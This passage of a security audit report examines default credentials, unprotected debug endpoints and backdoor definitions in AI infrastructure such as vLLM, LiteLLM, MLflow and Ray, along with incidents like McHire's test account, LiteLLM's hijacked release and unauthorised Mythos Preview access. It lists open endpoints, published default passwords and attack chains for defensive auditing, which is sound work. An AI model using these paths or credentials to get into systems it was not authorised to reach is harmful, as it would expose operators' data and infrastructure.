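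The disguise is a good test of Wysopal and Eng's method, which was then eight years old. A reviewer skimming a list of fixed text for anything like a password could easily have missed this line. But they also advised reviewers to concentrate on text that the program uses in comparisons. A debug template has no obvious reason to be compared with anything, so that step would probably have exposed the line.

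Juniper apparently did not know about the password. Bloomberg's *Juniper Breach Mystery Starts to Clear With New Details on Hackers* (2021) attributes it to APT 5, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, based on an internal document and two people involved in Juniper's investigation. By this account, the hackers got into the server where Juniper prepared new versions of ScreenOS, tampered with the encryption in 2012, and returned in 2014 to add the password. The 2014 date is uncertain, because Rapid7 had estimated from the affected versions that the password first appeared in late 2013. Juniper had noticed intrusions in 2012 and 2014 but took them for separate attempts to steal trade secrets.

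A customer who had asked Juniper in 2014 for a list of every built-in account would have got an honest but wrong answer, because Juniper didn't know about all of them. Auditors who can't inspect a product often have to rely on the vendor's written assurance, which covers only what the vendor knows.

Nobody has established how much harm the password did. Juniper said in 2015 that it knew of no malicious use, and by 2021 no victim other than Juniper had come to light. This is weak evidence that there were no other victims, because an intruder who logged in with the password had administrator rights and could delete the record of the login. Rapid7 points out that records copied to a separate logging server would have survived, so customers who kept such copies could check them for intrusions.

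The US government eventually set a deadline. The National Vulnerability Database (NVD) entry *CVE-2015-7755* shows that the cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to KEV, its list of vulnerabilities known to have been exploited, on 2 October 2025. Federal agencies had until 23 October to apply the fix or stop using the product. This duty was much stronger than the 2010 advice to control-system owners, but it came almost ten years after the fix. It also covered only one flaw in one product, so an agency with a similar password in another maker's firewall would have had no deadline.

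NVD files the flaw under CWE-287, "Improper Authentication", rather than CWE-798, the category for hard-coded credentials. That is defensible, because one of MITRE's simplified lists treats hard-coded credentials as a kind of improper authentication. But counts of these weaknesses depend on how carefully people label them, and a search for CWE-798 would miss one of the best-known fixed passwords of the past two decades.

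The other Juniper flaw would have been much harder for an auditor to find. Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018), in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, found that the intruders had only replaced a few constants in the software that generated random numbers for encryption. Whoever chose the new constants could know a related secret number that let them predict the generator's output and work out a connection's keys. Checkoway and colleagues put their own constants into a real NetScreen device and showed that they could decrypt a VPN connection this way.

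An auditor could not test for this flaw by typing something in, and Juniper said there was no way to detect whether anyone had exploited it. The altered constants also don't fit well under "hard-coded credentials", because nobody logs in with them. Both flaws gave the intruders secret access to the same product, but only the password led to a check that an ordinary auditor could run in a minute.

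### What made the finding workable

Testing is much easier if somebody has already found the password. Before December 2015, finding the one in Juniper's firewalls meant reverse-engineering their software. Once it was public, anyone responsible for a NetScreen device could try it with a made-up username and see whether the device let them in. Default passwords are even easier to test, because vendors often print them in the manual.

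MITRE rates source code review, manual or automated, as highly effective for finding unpublished passwords. It gives the same rating to disassembling the compiled program and examining the result by hand. For software that comes without source code, it suggests attaching a monitoring tool to the running program, logging in, and watching whether the program compares the input with a fixed value. This takes more skill than trying a list of passwords, but a second auditor could repeat it.

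Watching network traffic helped less. Fox-IT published rules that could detect the Juniper password in a Telnet session, because Telnet sends everything unencrypted. SSH, the other login service, encrypts the session, so for SSH the rules could only flag that outsiders were able to reach the device.

The remedy was usually clear, at least for the vendor. Berkeley turned DEBUG off, and Juniper deleted the comparison. Neither change removed anything most customers needed. Siemens had more work because its own software relied on the password, but it could still switch to a safer way of logging in. Customers could turn DEBUG off themselves if they had the source code and knew about the problem, but for the Juniper and Siemens products they had to wait for an update.

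Response teams did not always agree on severity. ICS-CERT gave the Siemens password a CVSS score of 10.0, the maximum, while CERT.hr's *CVE-2010-2772* (2010), the Croatian response team's record of the same flaw, gives 6.9. Both scores reflect the same potential damage, but ICS-CERT's is for an easy attack over a network, while the Croatian one is for a somewhat harder attack by someone already on the machine.

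That sort of disagreement is manageable because an auditor can check who can reach a particular database. MITRE rates the general likelihood of exploitation for hard-coded credentials as "High", which also supports a high starting point for them.

Debug code has no such common starting point. MITRE's examples for CWE-489 include a network hub whose debug function let users run any command on its operating system, and a smartphone whose debugging code helped only someone who already had some access to the phone.

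## Feature, misconfiguration or vulnerability? What AI software documents

Makers of AI deployment software usually know about the unguarded ways into their products, unlike Juniper, which didn't know that its firewalls accepted a secret password. They often describe these openings in public documentation, which makes them easier for an auditor to find but not to classify. One maker may call an opening a feature while another accepts a similar one as a vulnerability, even if both give a stranger much the same access.

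### The endpoints that vLLM's key doesn't cover

vLLM is an open-source inference server. An operator can start it with the option `--api-key`, and applications then have to send that key with their requests. But the key protects only some of the server's *endpoints*, the web addresses that each trigger one function. According to vLLM's *Security*, it covers the endpoints whose path begins with `/v1`, `/v2`, `/inference` or `/cohere`. The others answer anyone who can reach the same port.

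Suppose the insurer runs vLLM with a key. An auditor sends a chat request to `/v1/chat/completions` without the key, and vLLM rejects it. The auditor then tries `/invocations`, an endpoint for compatibility with Amazon's SageMaker service. vLLM responds, because `/invocations` leads to the same functions but doesn't check the key.

| Endpoint | What a caller without the key can do | When it is open |
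|---|---|---|
| `/invocations` | Use the model | By default |
| `/pause` | Stop the server from generating text | By default on servers that generate text |
| `/update_weights` | Change the model's weights | By default on servers that generate text |
| `/tokenizer_info` | Read the template that formats conversations for the model | Only if the operator turns it on |
| `/server_info` | Read the server's detailed configuration | Only in development mode |
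| `/collective_rpc` | Call any internal function of the engine that runs the model | Only in development mode |

Whether an endpoint needs the key depends on its address, not on how much damage it could do. For example, an operator can change a running model's behaviour by loading an adapter, a small set of extra weights. The endpoint for this is off by default, and it needs the key because it is under `/v1`. `/update_weights` can also change the model's behaviour, but it needs no key.

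Setting `VLLM_SERVER_DEV_MODE=1` turns on vLLM's *development mode*, which adds debug endpoints that the maintainers included deliberately. They keep the mode off by default, call one endpoint, `/collective_rpc`, "extremely dangerous" and tell operators never to enable the mode in production. If the insurer has no policy on debug endpoints, its management could adopt that instruction as the rule, and the auditor could then report a breach of it. A simple test is to request `/is_sleeping`, another development endpoint, which shouldn't disturb anything because it only reports whether the engine is asleep.

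The maintainers also tell operators not to rely on the key alone. They recommend a *reverse proxy*, a server that sits in front of vLLM and forwards only requests on an approved list. An auditor should test the setup through the proxy and again from inside the insurer's network, where a direct route to vLLM may still be open.

Documentation is no substitute for testing. An earlier version of vLLM's *Security* page listed `/inference/v1/generate` as protected by the API key, then later listed it as a way to bypass the key. The newest version no longer includes the second claim.

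The software also changes. vLLM has an optional second interface, gRPC, which runs on a separate port without authentication. The earlier version of the page described it as a way to generate text. In the newest version, a caller can also pause the server, start weight updates that the operator has configured, or shut down some engines. A company that approved the open port based on the earlier description could therefore get a more powerful interface with a routine upgrade.

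### LiteLLM's master key

Setting LiteLLM's master key also turns on authentication. Before version 1.82.0, a gateway without a master key gave every caller full administrator rights, according to The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin Key* (2026). A more cautious design would have rejected every caller if an engineer forgot to set the key.

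Setting a master key gives little protection if the engineer copies it from a published guide. In July 2026, LiteLLM's installation file contained the working master key `sk-1234`. A comment above it described the file's credentials as placeholders that operators should replace with their own random keys for anything beyond a local trial. But the file also included a single command that downloaded and ran it, so an engineer could start the gateway without seeing the comment. LiteLLM's *Gateway Quickstart*, a guide to setting up a shared gateway for a team, had used the same key in March with no warning beside it.

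The setup guide still used `sk-1234` on 9 September, but the maintainers had changed it by late November. LiteLLM's *Quickstart* now has the operator generate a random master key, and the gateway will not start without one. This should prevent the problem in new installations that follow the guide, but it doesn't protect gateways that already run with the old key.

The July file also set the *salt key*, which encrypts the provider keys that administrators enter, to a placeholder made of X's. LiteLLM cannot replace a salt key in place, and changing it makes every stored credential unreadable until someone re-enters it. An operator who later replaced only the master key may still have provider keys encrypted with the published placeholder, and anyone who stole a copy of the database could presumably decrypt them.

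Even with a random master key, LiteLLM's default administrator login is a weakness. The administrator's web pages accept a login from the server's settings, and the master key is the password unless the operator sets a separate one. LiteLLM's *Security Best Practices* calls this a "permanent, shared, cleartext admin credential" and recommends it only for setting up the first accounts. Everyone who has ever seen the credential can keep logging in, and the logs can't show which person made a change. At the insurer, closing the departed engineer's account would not have stopped that engineer from using the shared login. An operator can turn this login off after creating personal accounts, and LiteLLM's *Quick Start* says administrators see a warning banner until then.

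LiteLLM's security policy excludes attacks that depend on a setup mistake, such as not setting a master key, as "explicitly not in ..." (quoted in The Hacker News). LiteLLM (2026) does offer researchers $500 to $1,500 for finding unauthenticated access to protected data, so a researcher can earn a reward for getting past a master key but not for finding a gateway without one. This exclusion is reasonable for a reward scheme, since the maintainers can't fix somebody else's settings, but it is much less useful as a guide to what the insurer should worry about.

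### MLflow's default password

MLflow is an open-source platform for tracking machine-learning experiments and managing trained models. It can also work as an AI gateway and store provider keys. Login is off by default. When an operator enables it, MLflow creates an account called `admin` with the password `password1234`. MLflow's *Authentication with Username and Password* lists these credentials and recommends changing the password as soon as possible.

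MLflow's default password received a CVE even though its maker had disclosed it openly. Peter Girnus, a vulnerability researcher, reported it to MLflow in October 2025, and the Zero Day Initiative published its advisory, *MLflow Use of Default Password Authentication Bypass Vulnerability* (2026), in February. Anyone who logs in with the password can run code as the administrator. *CVE-2026-2635* (2026), a record from the Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE, rates the vulnerability's severity at 9.8, or critical.

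The score applies to a server where nobody has changed the default password. Once someone changes it, the published password no longer gives a stranger access. NVD's *CVE-2026-2635 Detail* (2026) lists two classifications for the flaw. Red Hat chose CWE-798, for hard-coded credentials, and Zero Day Initiative chose CWE-1393, for default passwords. The second fits better because the operator can change the password without waiting for MLflow to release a fix.

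It is less clear whether or when MLflow removed the default password. Zero Day Initiative said in February that MLflow had issued an update. But a May copy of Snyk's *Use of Default Credentials Affecting mlflow package* (2026) described the fix as merged into the project's code but not yet published, and MLflow's documentation still gave the old password in June. An auditor should try the default login even on a recent version. Reading the configuration file isn't enough, because MLflow uses the password in that file only when it creates the administrator's account. If an engineer edits the file afterwards, the old password will still work.

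CVE-2026-2635 is a critical vulnerability affecting MLflow servers whose operators turned on logins but kept the default password. Oddly, it doesn't cover servers with logins turned off, which require no password at all.

### The dispute over Ray

Ray is an open-source framework that spreads computing work, such as training a model, across a cluster of machines. Users submit jobs containing code, and Ray runs them. In 2023, the security company Bishop Fox reported that Ray did not check who was submitting a job. Anyone who could reach the right interface could delete other people's jobs or gain access to the operating system of every machine in the cluster.

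This became CVE-2023-48022, one of five CVEs that researchers filed against Ray at about the same time. Anyscale, the company behind Ray, fixed the other four but argued in its *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) that this one was not "a vulnerability, or even a bug". Ray is meant to run users' code, and Anyscale expected operators to keep untrusted machines away from the cluster. It had considered adding a login but feared that users would trust this "facade of security" too much. It still accepted that others might reasonably disagree, and promised to add authentication as an extra layer.

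That took two years. Saglam (2025), in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*, described authentication as "a missing layer" in Ray's security. Ray 2.52.0 let operators require a *token*, a secret shared by the cluster and its users, but left this off by default. Five days after Saglam's post, the security company VulnCheck filed a new CVE for the insecure default and scored it 9.3.

The CVE programme rejected the new CVE in less than a week because it "did not identify a valid vulnerability based on the vendor's product security model", according to NVD's *CVE-2025-34351*. It also overlapped with the 2023 entry, which remains in the database, labelled "Disputed" (NVD, *CVE-2023-48022 Detail*, 2023).

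A smaller flaw in Ray was recognised as a vulnerability in February 2026. Ray's dashboard blocked some kinds of request from web pages open in a user's browser, but its developers had failed to block delete requests. A malicious page could therefore delete jobs, which OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2271* (2026) rates 6.5, or medium. This was a flaw by the standard of Ray's own design, because Anyscale had tried to block such requests and missed a case. Letting strangers submit jobs directly did far more damage to security, but Ray was designed to allow it.

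MLflow's password also worked as its maintainers had documented, but it still got a CVE. One visible difference is that Anyscale disputed the report, while MLflow's maintainers issued a fix. So whether an access path has an undisputed CVE may depend partly on how the software's maker responds.

Anyscale is now changing the default. Under Ray's published schedule, version 2.59 turns on authentication for clusters on a user's own machine, and version 2.61 extends this to all clusters. According to the development version of the documentation, the main machine won't start without a token unless the operator opts out, in which case Ray will log a warning that anyone who can reach the cluster's ports can run code on it. The change would make the old default harder for the insurer to defend in an audit, though it doesn't prove that the default was a vulnerability.

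### Do any of these count as backdoors?

Thomas and Francillon define a backdoor as something intentional that its builder knows about and its user doesn't expect in the system. Anyscale's developers deliberately let Ray run jobs without a login, but an operator who has read the documentation expects this, so it isn't a backdoor for that operator. The same applies to MLflow's password, vLLM's development mode and `sk-1234`.

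Zdziarski's tests lead to the same conclusion. The makers disclosed what these features do, and an operator can change the passwords and leave development mode off. Ray's missing login was harder to deal with in 2023, when the operator had to block outside access, but Anyscale had disclosed that anyone who reached the cluster could run code on it. These are weak defaults and debug features, and an auditor who called them backdoors would be accusing the makers of concealment without evidence.

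vLLM's `/invocations` is a harder case. In the notation used earlier for the router, the server has an extra rule:

δ(locked, request to `/invocations`) = open

An operator who sets the `--api-key` option could easily believe that no such rule exists. The route is also ordinary, explicit code, which Thomas and Francillon treat as intentional. Under their framework, the endpoint therefore comes close to being a backdoor for an operator who never read the security page. That seems too harsh on a maker who published a list of the unprotected endpoints. Zdziarski's approach works better here because it starts with what the maker disclosed rather than what one operator believed.

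LiteLLM's old behaviour without a master key is harder to classify, but "unsafe default" seems a fair description. An operator could read a policy that calls a missing key a misconfiguration without learning that every caller will become an administrator. But nothing suggests that the developers meant to hide this, and they have since changed the behaviour.

### When the component comes inside another product

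An operator who installs vLLM or Ray can at least read its documentation, but a company that buys a finished product may not know that it contains either one. OpenUI, for instance, starts its own LiteLLM gateway, and someone who installs OpenUI has no obvious reason to look up LiteLLM's advice on master keys.

Zdziarski counted the Clipper chip's surveillance function as undisclosed because the telephone's manual didn't mention it. By that standard, a warning on vLLM's website informs the vendor that built vLLM into its product, but not a buyer whose manual never mentions vLLM.

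This could make the same endpoint a backdoor in one product and a weak default in another. If a vendor ships vLLM in development mode because an engineer forgot to turn it off, the endpoint is leftover debug access. If the vendor left the mode on so that its support staff could get into customers' servers without telling them, the endpoint would probably meet all of Zdziarski's tests. The buyer's auditor would see the same response from `/collective_rpc` in both cases. As with the D-Link router, the auditor can report the access and the missing disclosure without deciding why the mode was left on.

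A vendor can also add missing protections before the product reaches the customer. Red Hat includes Ray in its OpenShift AI platform, and version 3.0 isolates Ray clusters on the network and adds authentication by default. Customers benefit even if they have never heard of the dispute over Ray. An auditor would still need to check that nobody had turned these protections off.

Security warnings may not reach the buyer either. LiteLLM emails its paying Enterprise customers seven days before it publishes a major security update. A company that gets LiteLLM as part of another vendor's product would have to rely on that vendor to pass on the warning.

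Looking up CVEs for a vendor's list of components would work badly for the products discussed here. Snyk lists every MLflow version from 2.3.2 as affected, so a check by version number would flag a server whose administrator changed the password years ago. The same check would miss `sk-1234` on an up-to-date LiteLLM gateway. It would probably also miss the rejected Ray CVE, since NVD leaves rejected entries out of search results by default. The auditor should also ask which options each component starts with, and then test the endpoints directly.

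### Whose job is it to close the path?

The maintainers argue that operators must configure what they install. vLLM's developers can't see whether a server is on the open internet or on a laptop with one user, and they can't set up an operator's firewall. Administrators also need powers that would be dangerous if strangers had them.

LiteLLM, for example, lets an administrator create a route from the gateway to any web address. Shriki used this feature to reach the internal service that gives a cloud machine its credentials, and copied the credentials. LiteLLM's maintainers don't consider this a vulnerability and haven't changed the feature. That position is defensible if administrators are trustworthy. The Hacker News found no report of anyone using the technique against a real deployment.

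Shriki replies that a default key or missing authentication removes the barrier this argument depends on. Anyone who has seen the setup guide can act as an administrator on a gateway that accepts `sk-1234`.

The same disagreement affects severity scores. CVE-2026-59821 allowed an administrator to run Python code on the gateway by writing a *guardrail*, a check that screens prompts or replies. The LiteLLM project scored it 2.1, or low, in the advisory reproduced in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3478*. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-59821* gives 7.2, or important. The scores use different versions of CVSS, which may explain some of the gap. They also differ on the damage, which Red Hat rated high because the code could take over the whole gateway process. Both scores are based on an attacker who already has high privileges, so neither describes a gateway with the example key, which gives an attacker those privileges.

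Experience with other software suggests that telling operators to change a default doesn't work very well. The search software OpenSearch used to come with a default administrator password for demonstrations. Its maintainers warned users in the setup tool, in the documentation and on screen, but people kept moving demonstration systems into production with the password unchanged. From version 2.12.0, the maintainers gave up the convenience of a default and made users choose a strong password during the demonstration setup. They give no figures, so it is hard to say how common the problem was.

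Anyscale's worry about false confidence should be taken seriously. vLLM's key, for example, could make operators feel safer than they are. But this is a better argument for protecting every sensitive endpoint than for having no login, and Anyscale now favors authentication by default.

When a maker decides that something is "not a vulnerability", usually no patch or CVE alert follows, so the open path is likely to remain unless the insurer's own staff or auditors look for it.

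## Incidents in AI deployments and hosted services

Outsiders sometimes find an unprotected way into a system before the owner's staff or auditors do. Published accounts of six incidents from 2025 and 2026 are detailed enough to ask whether a check that auditors already use would have caught the problem. Four began with something developers had left behind or unprotected: a debug setting, a test account, a pair of test endpoints and a leaked key. The other two, at Anthropic and xAI, involved hosted services and depended on what a contractor, and probably an insider, could do with access they already had.

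### A debug mode left on

In 2026, after news reports that someone had hacked an AI agent at the consulting firm McKinsey in two hours, researchers at the security firm SRLabs examined another large organisation's AI assistant. *We don't need to hack your AI Agent to hack your AI* (Rehme, Piontek and Marx) describes how they got in but does not name the organisation.

The assistant's web page loaded a script containing the address of its backend server, which the browser needs to send requests. The server ran Django, a web framework, with debug mode switched on. In this mode, when a request causes an error, Django returns a debugging page that shows the data the program was handling and its *environment variables*, the settings it received when it started. The researchers sent one malformed request without logging in, and the server returned this page.

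Those settings included the administrator's username and password. The page also revealed the system prompt and a list of the server's endpoints, some of them undocumented. The researchers then used the password on Django's standard administration page, which anyone on the internet could reach and did not require a second factor. From there they could read every conversation, open files users had uploaded and change how the assistant behaved.

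The administration page also displayed login tokens that Microsoft's identity service had issued to the assistant's users. The tokens still worked. One that the researchers decoded let its holder search the organisation's entire staff directory, which they confirmed with a sample lookup. The directory held millions of accounts for past and present employees, so an intruder could have looked up far more people than had ever used the assistant.

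SRLabs reported the problems, and Rehme and colleagues write that the weaknesses no longer exist.

An ordinary audit check would very probably have caught the debug mode, which is a clear example of leftover debug code (CWE-489). There are two ways to check for it, and neither requires knowledge of language models. An auditor can send a request that should fail and read the reply, a test that a second auditor could repeat in a minute. Someone with access to the server could look up the setting.

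The severity would have been easier to misjudge. An auditor who stopped at the debug page might have reported a minor leak of technical details, when the real danger was the password stored in the settings. Turning off debug mode would not have been enough, because the password was easy to guess. The researchers joke that they could have found it on Wikipedia's list of the most common passwords. The administration page therefore deserved its own finding.

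Rehme and colleagues blame managers' hurry to launch AI assistants, which leaves little attention for the servers around the model. This seems plausible, but they give no evidence about how this organisation worked. It may have had a good rule about debug modes but left the assistant off the list of systems to check.

### The McHire test account

Many McDonald's franchisees screen job applicants through McHire, a website with a chatbot called Olivia. The chatbot's maker, Paradox.ai, set up a test account for the site in 2019, according to Communications of the ACM. The username and the password were both "123456", and the account still worked in June 2025.

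The security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry first tried *prompt injection* on the chatbot, writing text meant to trick the model into ignoring its instructions, but this failed. HotHardware's *Super-Size Security Fail* reports that they then noticed a login link for Paradox.ai's staff and guessed the password.

The account made them administrators of a "test restaurant", Carroll wrote in a passage quoted by Futurism. That would have been fairly harmless if the account had reached only test data. But McHire had a second flaw, which was that its server did not check whether an account was allowed to see the requested record. Changing a number in the request could therefore bring up a real applicant's record.

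Krebs on Security (2025) reports that 64 million records were exposed, meaning an intruder could have reached them, including names, email addresses and phone numbers. Paradox.ai said that the researchers had viewed and downloaded only five chats with candidates' information, and that it had no record of any other outsider using the account.

The researchers contacted Paradox.ai on 30 June, and the company fixed the problem within a few hours, according to its *Responsible Security Update* (2025). The company admitted that it should have closed the account long before. Its chief legal officer said, "We own this" (AI Magazine, 2025). McDonald's said it was disappointed in its vendor.

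Paradox.ai called the lapse isolated, but Krebs on Security found signs that weak passwords at the company were not limited to the test account. Malware had recently stolen hundreds of passwords from a Paradox.ai developer's device, and many were weak or recycled. At some point the developer had used the same seven-digit password for Paradox.ai accounts belonging to several large customers. Paradox.ai replied that few of the stolen passwords were still valid.

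McHire is the most useful of these cases for judging audits because Paradox.ai had passed some. In February 2019 it announced that it had completed audits for ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, and SOC 2 Type II, a report on how well a service company's controls worked over a period. Krebs on Security asked how a company with such a password could have passed. Paradox.ai replied that in 2019 it had not held its contractors to the same standards as its own staff.

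A simpler explanation may be that the account, which also dates from 2019, didn't exist when the auditors did their work. The annual penetration tests are much stronger evidence of a gap, because Paradox.ai itself says they missed a password that an outsider could guess. The company doesn't explain why. The testers may never have tried the staff login page, or the company may have excluded it from the tests.

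An auditor could have found the test account without guessing its password. Auditors routinely check for unused accounts by requesting a list of all accounts with their last login dates and querying those not used for a long time. Nobody had logged in to the test account since 2019, so it should have been near the top of the list, provided that the list included test accounts.

The company had also required its partners to use single sign-on with a second factor since 2020. The researchers logged in to the test account with only a password, so the rule was evidently never enforced on that account. An audit that checked only whether the rule existed would have missed this.

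McDonald's was in a weaker position because McHire was a hosted service, and auditors for McDonald's and its franchisees presumably could not list Paradox.ai's accounts. They could have asked Paradox.ai for the list, or for the penetration testers' report and its scope. They would have learned very little about this account from a certificate alone.

### LiteLLM's test endpoints

The official CVE record, MITRE's *LiteLLM* (2026), describes a flaw, CVE-2026-42271, in two LiteLLM endpoints for previewing an MCP tool before saving its settings. Those settings can include a command, which LiteLLM then runs. The endpoints checked that the caller had a valid key, but not that the key belonged to an administrator. From version 1.74.2 until the fix in 1.83.7, anyone with an ordinary user's key could therefore run commands on the machine running LiteLLM.

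The record lists no discoverer. LiteLLM connects the problem to an advisory that OX Security published in April 2026 about an MCP software development kit that runs any command it receives. LiteLLM's endpoints passed commands to this kind of code without first checking whether the caller was authorized to issue them.

At the insurer, a claims handler with a key for sending ordinary requests could have used the flaw to read every colleague's work.

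LiteLLM kept the endpoints but restricted them to administrators. It also stressed, correctly, that exploiting the flaw required a valid key, but this requirement offered little protection on a gateway that accepted `sk-1234`. LiteLLM later fixed a separate flaw that, under certain conditions, could let a caller reach protected management endpoints without any key.

The CVE record appeared on 8 May, and CISA added the flaw to KEV on 8 June, citing evidence of active exploitation, as The Hacker News (2026) reports. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-42271* (2026) gives 22 June as the deadline for federal agencies to act. CISA acted far more quickly than it had on the Juniper password.

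GCVE's *CVE-2026-42271* (2026) shows that activity aimed at this flaw was still reaching the Shadowserver Foundation's *honeypots*, decoy machines that record attempted break-ins, on 7 November. The figures had fallen by then, averaging 29 over 30 days compared with 65 over 90 days. Neither honeypot records nor a KEV listing shows how many real gateways attackers got into. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes attacks on real LiteLLM gateways alongside credential theft and *cryptomining*, the use of someone else's machine to earn cryptocurrency.

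After 8 May, an auditor could have caught the flaw by comparing the gateway's version number with the CVE record. Before then, the auditor would have had to take an ordinary user's key, call each function meant for administrators, and check whether the gateway rejected the call. Testers routinely do this on other web software, but it takes far longer than looking up a version number, and few companies would pay for it on a product they didn't write.

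The maker is better placed to do it. After attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM in March 2026, the company hired Veria Labs to audit the gateway. Version 1.83.0 included several security fixes but still had the open endpoints. Perhaps the auditors hadn't reached that part of the code, or they had reported the problem and the fix was still to come.

The CVE record classifies the flaw as command injection, under CWE-77 and CWE-78, although each endpoint's URL contains the word "test". This classification is reasonable, since the developers meant to ship the endpoints and forgot only to check who was calling them. In Thomas and Francillon's terms, the flaw looks like an accidental vulnerability, because the developers' own idea of the system probably did not include the open route. But anyone searching for leftover debug features by their CWE number would not find it.

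### The leaked key and the hijacked release

LiteLLM's other incident began on 27 May 2026, when someone at the company put a configuration file in a public code repository. The file contained the master key to a copy of the LiteLLM Agent Platform, an experimental tool for running AI agents that propose changes to code. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) explains that the company soon noticed, overwrote the file and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key.

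Overwriting a file in a shared repository doesn't necessarily remove the old version. Jensen and Wang's own report links to the old version. On 10 October, 136 days after the leak, an attacker used the key to enter the platform.

The platform also held a much more valuable credential, a token for GitHub, where LiteLLM develops its software. LiteLLM had supplied it so that the agents could propose changes. The token belonged to the account that owned the company's whole GitHub organisation, and nobody had limited its permissions, so a token issued for an experiment gave access to all the company's repositories. It also counted as having already passed two-factor login.

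The attacker used the token to collect more credentials, including those of two engineers, and searched other internal systems, mainly for keys to model providers. The attack on LiteLLM's users came eleven days later. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) gives most of the times below, and Jensen and Wang give the time when the company found out. PyPI is the main public index of Python packages.

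| 21 October 2026 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:08 to 11:08 | The attacker overrides the protections on the release system and points it at a lookalike repository. |
| About 11:40 | The release system publishes a malicious LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI. |
| 11:46 | The same version appears as ready-to-run container images. |
| 12:06 | Lidor Machluf, a researcher at the security company Upwind, reports the attack. |
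| Shortly before 13:00 | LiteLLM's staff become aware of the malicious release. |
| 13:23 | PyPI quarantines the package. |
| 14:20 | The last malicious images are gone. |

LiteLLM normally required an engineer to start a release and a special account, locked to a physical device in its office, to approve it. The company had relaxed this rule earlier that week to publish fixes faster, so any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker had two engineers' tokens. Jensen and Wang point out that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the rule anyway, so restoring it alone would not have been enough.

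The malicious version stole credentials from the machines that installed it. Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. Criminals use stolen accounts to run models at the owner's expense.

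The number of victims is uncertain. One company's automated systems may download a package many times, so the 49,000 downloads probably came from far fewer companies, but a single infected machine can hold keys to many systems. By 26 October no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

LiteLLM responded by removing all but one trusted account from its GitHub organisation and began revoking all its tokens. According to a later LiteLLM update, it also began signing releases without a stored signing key in November, so attackers can no longer steal one.

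LiteLLM had already found the leak, which is the purpose of the code scans auditors often recommend, but it had not confirmed that the old key had stopped working. An auditor could take the year's list of leaked credentials and ask for proof that each was revoked, or send a harmless request with each and see whether the system refuses it. This is no harder than testing a default password. Staff had recognised the leak and marked the key for revocation but did not carry the procedure through, so a review of the written procedure might well have found nothing wrong.

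The token's excessive rights warranted a separate finding. The leaked master key would have done much less damage if the platform's token could only propose changes to a few repositories.

None of these checks would have helped the insurer as a LiteLLM user. It could have replaced its master key, closed old accounts and passed its own audit, and still installed version 1.107.0 that morning. Waiting a few days before installing routine updates would have protected it, though the same delay is dangerous when an update fixes a flaw that attackers are already using.

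The leaked key was an ordinary administrator's credential, so it doesn't meet either strict definition of a backdoor. The Hacker News reports that the malicious release, by contrast, installed a backdoor, which the attacker had built deliberately and LiteLLM's users didn't know about.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Each of the four incidents above left something that an auditor with the right access could test directly. This is much less true of the next two, in which the provider ran the model itself and apparently nobody needed a default password or forgotten account.

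Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from general release because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Selected organisations got access for defensive work. On the same day, a small group from a private Discord channel also began using it.

SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the group got in with the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. The members also needed the model's web address, which they apparently guessed from the way Anthropic names the addresses of its other models, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, adds that they knew the naming pattern from data that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup.

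All three articles draw on one Bloomberg report, published on 21 April. Bloomberg had seen screenshots and a live demonstration, so there is good evidence that the group could use the model, but less for how the group gained access. The articles do not say whether Anthropic had noticed anything before Bloomberg asked.

According to Bloomberg's source, the group had used the model regularly for two weeks, though not for cybersecurity. Nothing in the reports suggests that the group obtained the model's weights or other customers' data.

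Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through "one of our third-party vendor environments" and had no evidence that the activity had gone beyond the vendor or affected its own core systems. According to VKTR, by late April the company had not confirmed exactly how the group got in or whether it had cut off the access.

Testing for default or shared passwords would not have caught this, because the contractor's credentials were genuine. The guessed address is in some ways a distraction, since web addresses are not secret and guessing one should achieve nothing if the server checks whether the account may use the model at that address.

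That leaves two possibilities. The contractor's account may not have been entitled to Mythos Preview, in which case the server failed to enforce the limit. This would resemble McHire's second flaw, and an auditor could test for it by logging in as a contractor and requesting a model outside the contract. Or the account may have been entitled to the model, and the employee let other people use it. The server would then have worked as intended, and an auditor would instead have to check, for example, how many contractors had access, whether each still needed it, and whether anyone watched for unusual use.

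The second possibility is hard to control by testing. David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Fortune that thousands of people probably had access across the companies involved, and that a leak "was bound to happen". If his estimate is right, reviewing access for thousands of people at dozens of companies would be a large job.

In both cases, Anthropic, its contractor or an auditor they let in would have to do the work. A customer such as the insurer could only ask how the provider limits contractors' access.

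### Grok's system prompt

In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok repeatedly brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in its replies on the social network X, after someone edited its system prompt. Some people at xAI need that access to maintain the product.

People noticed the change because Grok's replies on X were public. xAI then explained that at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone had made an "unauthorised modification" to the prompt of the bot that writes those replies. According to the company's statement, quoted by IT-Online, the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, which violated xAI's policies. Neowin points out that xAI did not say who was responsible.

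Nobody is reported to have gained access to users' data or to xAI's other systems. The change let one person influence what Grok told a very large audience, and the only visible sign was Grok's replies. A subtler instruction might have lasted much longer. If the insurer's provider altered a hidden prompt so that summaries left out one kind of complaint, the claims handlers might never notice.

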